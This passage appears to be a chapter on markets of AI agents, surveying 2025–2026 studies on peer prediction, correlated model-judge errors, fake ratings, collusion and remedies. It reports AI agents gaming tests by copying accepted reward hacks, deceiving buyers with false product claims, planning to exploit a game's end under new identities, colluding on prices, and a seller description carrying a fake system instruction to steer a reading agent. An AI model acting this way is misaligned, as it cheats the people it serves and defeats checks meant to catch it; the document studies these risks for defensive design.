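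Some newer methods compare reports on many items and pay less for unsurprising agreement, so a reviewer who always gives the same verdict earns little. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show how reviewers can get around this. Students who grade each other's essays could base their grades on length or obvious spelling mistakes. These grades would vary from essay to essay and match closely, but contain little information about quality. The researchers prove that if such easily checked clues exist, no method that only compares reports and works without knowing the probabilities can guarantee that reviewers always earn most by being honest. Reviewing agents could use an answer's length, number of citations or confident tone in the same way.

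Some researchers recommend comparing a random sample of reports with a trusted assessment and paying a fixed amount for the rest. This makes honesty each reviewer's best choice, whatever the other reviewers do. It also requires fewer trusted assessments than combining them with any suitable peer-prediction method the researchers knew of.

Suppose a reviewing agent matches the trusted verdict 80% of the time if it reads the answer and 50% of the time if it guesses. Reading costs 0.4 cents, and the buyer checks one review in eight. If the buyer pays a bonus of 10.7 cents each time a checked review matches, the agent's expected gain from reading just covers the cost. Someone has to provide the trusted verdicts, but these can include mistakes as long as the mistakes don't favour a particular verdict.

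### How people responded

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers recruited more than 3,000 participants and told them a story about Halloween. In the story, each group visits a house that gives out two kinds of sweets in unknown proportions. Each player secretly receives one sweet and reports its kind to a clown, who pays the players according to how their reports compare. Most games lasted 20 rounds.

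Under one payment rule, players each earn $1.50 or $1.20 a round if they all always name the same sweet, but average only $0.91 if they are honest. With rules like this, most players ended up coordinating on a report unrelated to the sweet they had. Other rules made it unprofitable for everyone to give the same report, which stopped the coordination but didn't make players honest. When payment didn't depend on other players' reports, most people consistently told the truth.

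Lying in this game took no more effort than telling the truth, whereas a real reviewer also has to do the reading. Other experiments have had better results, including several that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite. Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods of this kind, noted that most are too complex to explain easily to participants, and called for more experiments. Language models might be better than people at understanding the rules, but also at finding the profitable way to cheat.

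### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted peer prediction to written answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates the probability that model B would give the answer it gave, first without seeing model A's answer to the same question and then after reading it. A's score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. If reading A's answer raises the probability of B's from 20% to 40%, A scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The expert only has to estimate how one answer bears on another, which it can do without having the right answer.

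A Llama model with 8 billion parameters became less accurate after training on deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

Using a model as a judge is a cheaper alternative, but a strong model can fool a weak judge. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times as large as the expert.

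The method is also cheap enough for small purchases. Scoring about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics chip, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge. At $2.50 an hour, the method costs 0.14 to 0.54 cents a question, although the buyer also has to pay for a second answer to compare.

The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers, which they hid from the method and used to measure accuracy. They made the models deceptive through training or instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how a seller trying to maximise its income would behave. The proofs cover one model that deceives alone, not several that deceive together. Peer prediction rewards a seller for reporting what it believes, but sellers may share a false belief. In the training experiment, the four models that answered were copies of each other, with one told to deceive. If the honest copies all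 made the same mistake, each wrong answer would help the expert predict the others and would score well.

### When models make the same mistakes

How much does it help if two model judges accept an answer? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

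Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second judges accept, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent.

Suppose half the answers on sale are false, and each judge misjudges 20% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones. If one judge accepts an answer, there is a 20% chance that it is false. If two judges with independent errors accept it, the chance falls to 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both judges accept 9.8% of false answers instead of 4%, and the chance that an answer they both accept is false is 12%.

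Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Using models from different companies helped little. Under one method of reading the models' internal judgements, this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly. Making the judges more accurate helps more. In the example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share from 9.8% to 8.2%, while reducing each judge's error rate from 20% to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

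Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation).

On the main set of questions, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5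 and 2.5 percentage points. But a buyer may not know which judge is best, and a panel can still beat the average judge.

Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

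Better models may not make agreement a more reliable check on answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of results and 60% in another, about twice the rate expected by chance or more. More accurate models had more similar errors, so although they make fewer mistakes, agreement between them is less useful for finding the ones that remain.

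A buyer who doesn't know the truth can still catch some shared errors by asking each judge about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions. A judge that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues with 100 such pairs, two judges both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim too. The buyer can be sure of at least six shared errors. The other four stay hidden because judges that accept only the false claim look the same to the buyer as judges that are right. The check is therefore least useful with judges that rarely contradict themselves.

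A majority vote among models can discard a correct answer that one of them found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The study concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in sources, rather than from consensus. A buyer of a legal opinion may therefore get more from the statute the opinion relies on than from another model's vote.

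## Deception, false reputations and collusion

Model judges with a shared blind spot mislead a buyer by accident. Sellers, raters and checkers can also deceive the buyer deliberately, alone or together, and one operator can pose as many independent parties.

### False descriptions

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. The platform fixed the prices. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product, $1 on an honest low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality one that it advertised as high-quality. The buyer of a falsely advertised product lost $4. Nobody told the sellers to lie, but with only ratings to restrain them, they sold an average of 45.8 falsely advertised products per run, about 13% of all sales.

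The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a "warrant", a deposit of $8 on a high-quality claim. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if it was false. A cheated buyer who challenged came out $3 ahead, so it had good reason to do so. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the lie earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* is above 25%. Counterfeit sales fell to 14.0 per run, about 3% of the total, and buyers and sellers both earned more.

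Each version had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. When the researchers added messages about a price war, warrants made little difference (8.0 counterfeit sales with them and 9.8 without). A challenge in the simulation always revealed the truth, which is realistic for a dataset with missing columns but not for a legal opinion.

One operator can run several dishonest sellers. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers, in which one dishonest operator controlled up to nine of the seller accounts. The operator's cars were worth $5,000 each, but each account advertised them as much better, in its own writing style. A buyer who paid $42,500, the lowest price for a car in mint condition, lost $37,500. Whenever an account's approval rating fell below 30%, the operator replaced it with a new account that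 started at 80%.

With three accounts, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers used. The buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten a round to six. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the operator's accounts fell to 40–50%, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues then instructed buyers to compare each price with the claimed condition and the seller's rating. With six dishonest accounts, this cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% and took the buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

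Extra accounts can also hurt buyers by making the list of offers longer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

### Hidden instructions and harmful tools

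A seller can use its text to attack the agent that reads it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, one restaurant's description appeared to end, then continued with a fake system instruction to choose that restaurant every time. A stronger version was a fake emergency alert that the authorities had closed a rival over an *E. coli* outbreak. A seller could put the same kind of attack in a purchased report, since the buyer's agent expects to read several pages from a stranger.

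Suppose an agent can spend $100 of its principal's money, and one in 10,000 purchased answers contains an instruction that gets the agent to send the full $100 to the seller. The expected loss is 1 cent per answer, a third of the price of a three-cent answer. If a copy of the agent reads the answer instead, and that copy can spend only 10 cents, the expected loss falls to a thousandth of a cent.

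Limiting the reading copy's authority isn't enough if it passes the full text to an agent with more authority. For the battery factory, the reading copy could pass on only a date and a supplier's name from a fixed list. A hidden instruction can't fit into those two fields, but the name could still be false. The main agent also loses any context that doesn't fit, such as the news that the factory had closed for repairs.

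Harmful code is more dangerous because it acts directly. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a software package for sending email from AI agents had begun secretly copying every message to its developer. Earlier versions had worked normally, so a buyer who tested one of those and accepted updates automatically would have had no warning. The package was free, but a paid tool could do the same. A buyer can avoid this by keeping to the tested version. An email tool needs network access, so the buyer also has to restrict which addresses it can send to.

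### When a good name is worth keeping

Ratings encourage honesty because a seller that cheats can lose future sales. The seller in the audit example charges 3 cents for work that costs it 2, so it earns 1 cent by doing the work and 3 cents by sending junk. If sending junk once would end its business, it earns at least as much by being honest as long as it expects at least three sales, counting the present one.

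This depends on the profit margin. If competition pushes the price down to 2.1 cents, the seller earns 0.1 cents from honest work and 2.1 cents from junk, so it must expect at least 21 sales for honesty to be worthwhile. Price competition therefore weakens reputation as a safeguard, because the seller earns less from keeping a good one.

The incentive also disappears when a seller plans to leave. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they exit. In their own simulation, they questioned sellers before the sellers acted. All of those questioned planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity.

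A seller that can get a new identity for free faces no penalty for cheating. Suppose a dishonest seller can serve 100 buyers before the first bad rating appears. If it earns $3 by cheating them all and $1 by serving them honestly, a new identity must cost at least $2 to deter it. An honest newcomer must also pay the $2 and needs 200 sales to earn it back, so a specialist that expects to sell only 50 answers would not join.

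### Ratings in ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering AI agents and rating them on a blockchain. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can create an identity, and anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

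| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
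| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers flagged raters whose accounts received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving them the same few scores and labels, which looks much more like a script than customers.

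On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had sent any payment of the type x402 uses for dollar-backed coins.

The scores are also easy to move. The standard sets no scale, so some raters give marks out of 5, others give marks out of 100, and a few enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary is a plain average. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, an attacker needs a single rating of

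(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range 0–100 makes this only slightly harder. To raise an agent's average from *m* to *τ*, the attacker then needs *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect ratings, where *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base. The median agent needs only one, and it had received about 70 cents in payments, roughly 259 times the cost of the fake rating.

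Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a median instead of an average, proof of a real transaction, a cap on the influence of accounts with the same funder, and a stake that raters can lose. Some of these would do little on their own. A median resists manipulation only while fake ratings are in the minority, and flagged raters supply over 90% of the ratings on two of the three blockchains. Sellers can fake proof of payment by buying from themselves, which costs them almost nothing on x402. ERC-8004 also plans a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which would be harder to fake, but nobody had deployed it on these blockchains by the end of the study.

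### Buyers that underpay

Buyers can cheat as well. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a testbed in which 25 agents, based on five models, hire one another to write code, analyse data and prepare documents. The buyer picks a bid, receives the work, and then decides how much to pay, with a minimum of half the bid. Both sides keep a payment history. Every six rounds, the system removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

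After computing costs, the market created 1.58 times as much value per completed task as agents that did all their own tasks. But buyers paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of the adequate work. They recognised excellent work and complete failures but were poor at telling apart anything in between. Among tasks that scored above zero but below half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16).

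Agents that paid their contractors more fully tended to finish richer (a correlation of 0.44). A good payment history may have attracted better contractors, but richer agents may also have been more able to afford full payment, or some models may have been better at both earning and paying. Pairs of agents also hired each other far more often than expected by chance.

When Liu and colleagues showed agents which model they were dealing with, trade between different models collapsed, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both, perhaps because an agent that may soon disappear has little reason to build a good reputation. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative didn't reliably reduce payment problems.

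### When two sellers keep the price high

Two sellers with the same data would normally undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of delivery. But if they meet repeatedly, each may prefer to keep its price high. Suppose that at a high price they split a profit of 10 equally each round. A seller that undercuts takes all 10 once, but its rival then cuts its price to cost for good, and neither earns anything afterwards.

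Let *δ* be the weight a seller puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the seller is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the price high is worth 5 + 5*δ* + 5*δ*² + …, or 5/(1 − *δ*). Undercutting is worth 10. The high price can therefore last if

5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 10, which means *δ* ≥ 1/2.

With *n* sellers, each gets 10/*n* a round, and the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Five sellers need a weight of at least 0.8, and ten need 0.9.

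The sellers also have to notice a price cut. If noticing it takes *k* rounds, the undercutter collects 10 in each round, and collusion between two sellers requires *δ*^*k* ≥ 1/2. A delay of three rounds raises the minimum weight from 0.5 to 0.79, and a delay of ten raises it to 0.93. Secret discounts make collusion harder because they take longer to notice.

Agents that change prices every minute have almost no reason to discount the next round, so the weight they give it may be very close to 1. At a weight of 0.99, the formula allows even 100 sellers to keep prices high without any agreement or messages, as long as they expect a price cut to start a price war. The formula shows that a high price could last, but not that sellers would ever reach one.

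### From learning algorithms to language models

The idea that pricing programs might collude on their own dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), and became a major topic with a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of what each will earn. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

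Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later replaced the learning programs with GPT-4, which needs no training for a particular market. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds, see each other's past prices, and carry written plans from one round to the next. GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the researchers rewound a run and inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's plans, the agent's next price went up.

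The prompt's wording strongly affected how often prices ended above the competitive level. In Garra's version, this happened in 76% of runs when the prompt told agents to avoid harming profitability, and in 29% when it instead mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. Neither prompt suggested collusion.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set each agent's patience through its instructions.

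| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a model less than half the size | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

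The results mostly fit the formula, in which impatience, poor information and more sellers all make collusion harder. The exception was markets with three sellers, which took longer to settle but ended up with the highest prices. A difference in model size didn't help buyers either, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

The products in these experiments were similar but not identical, which softens competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, which is closer to selling copies of the same dataset. After ten million rounds between conventional learning programs, prices had fallen close to cost in 25 of 28 pairings. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw every past price, including their rival's, but brought prices down almost to cost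 when they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their prices every 25 or 50 rounds.

An outsider can also bring down a high price. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simple learning program that slightly undercut it. The program took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell.

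### How realistic the experiments are

All these markets are simulations with a fixed set of sellers. Real sellers of data also face competition from anyone who can buy a copy and resell it, and from buyers who can do the search themselves. Early learning programs needed so many rounds of practice that the market might change before they learned anything. Language models don't have that limitation, but their behaviour depends on prompts and settings that the experimenters chose.

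Pricing agents can also compete too aggressively. Karten and colleagues had five firms sell the same product for a simulated year to customers who each compared three prices. When Gemini 3 Flash set the prices, the firms undercut one another until 87% of them went bankrupt, and the survivors charged more than three times their cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did, and prices settled at about twice the cost.

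Evidence from real markets points to higher prices in at least some cases. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists four such studies, including one of American rental housing. Keppo and colleagues describe another, in which profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. These studies concern conventional software. Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced much public data, so its effect on real prices is still unknown.

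Having many sellers doesn't guarantee competition between agents, because one owner can control several accounts. Ten accounts with the same owner can quote ten different prices and still act as a monopoly. A buyer that counts accounts will then overestimate the competition, just as it can overestimate the number of satisfied customers.

### Checkers and raters who collude

A seller can bribe a checker to approve bad work. In the audit example, a seller caught sending junk loses its 3-cent price and a 17-cent deposit. If it has sent junk and knows an audit is coming, it would pay up to 20 cents for a false pass, twice the 10 cents the auditor earns for the audit. Test files that the buyer knows are bad will catch a lazy auditor but not a corrupt one, which can report honestly on every file except those it was bribed to pass.

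Having a different auditor repeat some audits works better. Suppose the second auditor repeats 5% of audits and catches 80% of the false passes it rechecks. A 20-cent bribe isn't worth taking if the first auditor would lose at least $5 when caught. The repeats add an average of half a cent to the cost of each audit, or about 0.06 cents per sale when one sale in eight is audited.

The seller may also own some of the auditors. If it owns half of those available and each audit goes to a random one, the chance that an audit catches junk falls from 80% to 40%, and the buyer has to audit 25% of sales instead of 12.5%. A seller that can register auditors for a few cents each could own nearly all of them.

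Raters can collude by trading praise or by all giving the same report, which can pay more than honest work under simple peer prediction. The groups of raters on ERC-8004 mostly didn't need a payment scheme to collude, since ratings there cost almost nothing to post. Agents can also coordinate covertly, so a lack of suspicious messages doesn't prove they are acting independently.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

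Dishonesty can also spread without any plan to collude. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The accepted cheat showed agents a method that worked and suggested that it was allowed.

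Rejecting the cheat afterwards reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better as long as nobody had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

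Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but the OpenAI models and the two open models that Vaid tested all cheated more after seeing one. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and the agents were teammates rather than rival sellers.

A marketplace for code could still recreate these conditions by publishing accepted work as examples for other sellers. If a buyer's tests contain a mistake, other sellers may learn to exploit it from one accepted workaround. Labeling that code "rejected" would leave the method visible, so the marketplace should remove the code and correct the test.

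### How much agents should see

More information about a market doesn't always help the agents trading in it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in three kinds of trade. Agents knew either only their own values, their own values and how the other side's ranked, or both sides' exact values.

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and a pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Replacing rankings with exact figures cut the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and those of Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4% to 62.1%. The right buyers and sellers were still paired, but each side tried to take more of the gain.

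Suppose an answer costs a seller 2 cents to produce and is worth 14 cents to the buyer. If each has only a rough idea of the other's position, the buyer might offer 9 and the seller might ask for 6, and they trade at 7.5. If both know the exact figures, the buyer may offer 3 and the seller may ask for 13, so they don't trade and lose the 12-cent gain.

When two agents could talk and exchange several kinds of goods, the effect of exact figures depended on the model. They lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact figures, because good exchanges were harder to find without them. A mediator that knew everything and proposed the deal came close to the best possible result. For trade in information, this suggests giving exact values to a trusted matching program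 and only rough ones to the agents, though the program's operator would know how far it could push every price.

These are small games in which the researchers knew everyone's true values. They measured the variation between markets, but not how much a model's answers change when it repeats the same market.

### What the remedies cost

Independent checkers cost money on every sale, and they are independent only if somebody verifies who owns them. Choosing the checker at random after delivery makes bribery harder, because the seller doesn't know in advance which checker will be chosen, but it also prevents the buyer from choosing a specialist it trusts.

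Requiring a fee, a refundable deposit or a legal identity check for each new identity discourages fake sellers, raters and checkers. A fee is simple but drives away small honest sellers. A deposit is less of a burden. At an interest rate of 10% a year, locking up $2 costs an honest seller 20 cents a year. A legal identity check reduces the user's privacy and needs someone to carry it out. Large operators can still afford many identities under any of these rules, so the price of an identity has to rise with the amount an operator can steal under it before buyers notice.

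Limits on shared price data make it harder for sellers to follow and punish each other. Bichler and colleagues found that, in a version of their market with similar rather than identical products, hiding rivals' prices and summarising past results lowered prices more than any other single change. But buyers need to compare prices, so a seller can still learn a rival's price by posing as a buyer and asking for a quote. A marketplace could show quotes only to buyers that have put down money for a purchase, but this would also slow down honest buyers who want to compare prices.

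Competition law covers some of this conduct. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords, targeted data sharing between competitors. But laws against price-fixing mainly prohibit agreements, and two agents can keep prices high without making one. Investigators also need an owner to hold responsible and records of what each agent could see, because its instructions alone may look innocent.

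Damages must be large to deter collusion. If each of the two sellers expects to pay 1.5 a round in damages for as long as the price stays high, it keeps 3.5 of its 5, and the minimum weight it must put on the next round for collusion to last rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Agents that trade every minute would easily exceed that weight. To deter them, expected damages must be almost 5 a round, for example with a penalty of three times the profit and a one-in-three chance of being caught.

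Garra tried three remedies on the DeepSeek agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Expected damages brought prices close to that level. Adding another active seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. Low entry costs could encourage new sellers to join a marketplace, but they would also make it easier for one operator to register under many false names.
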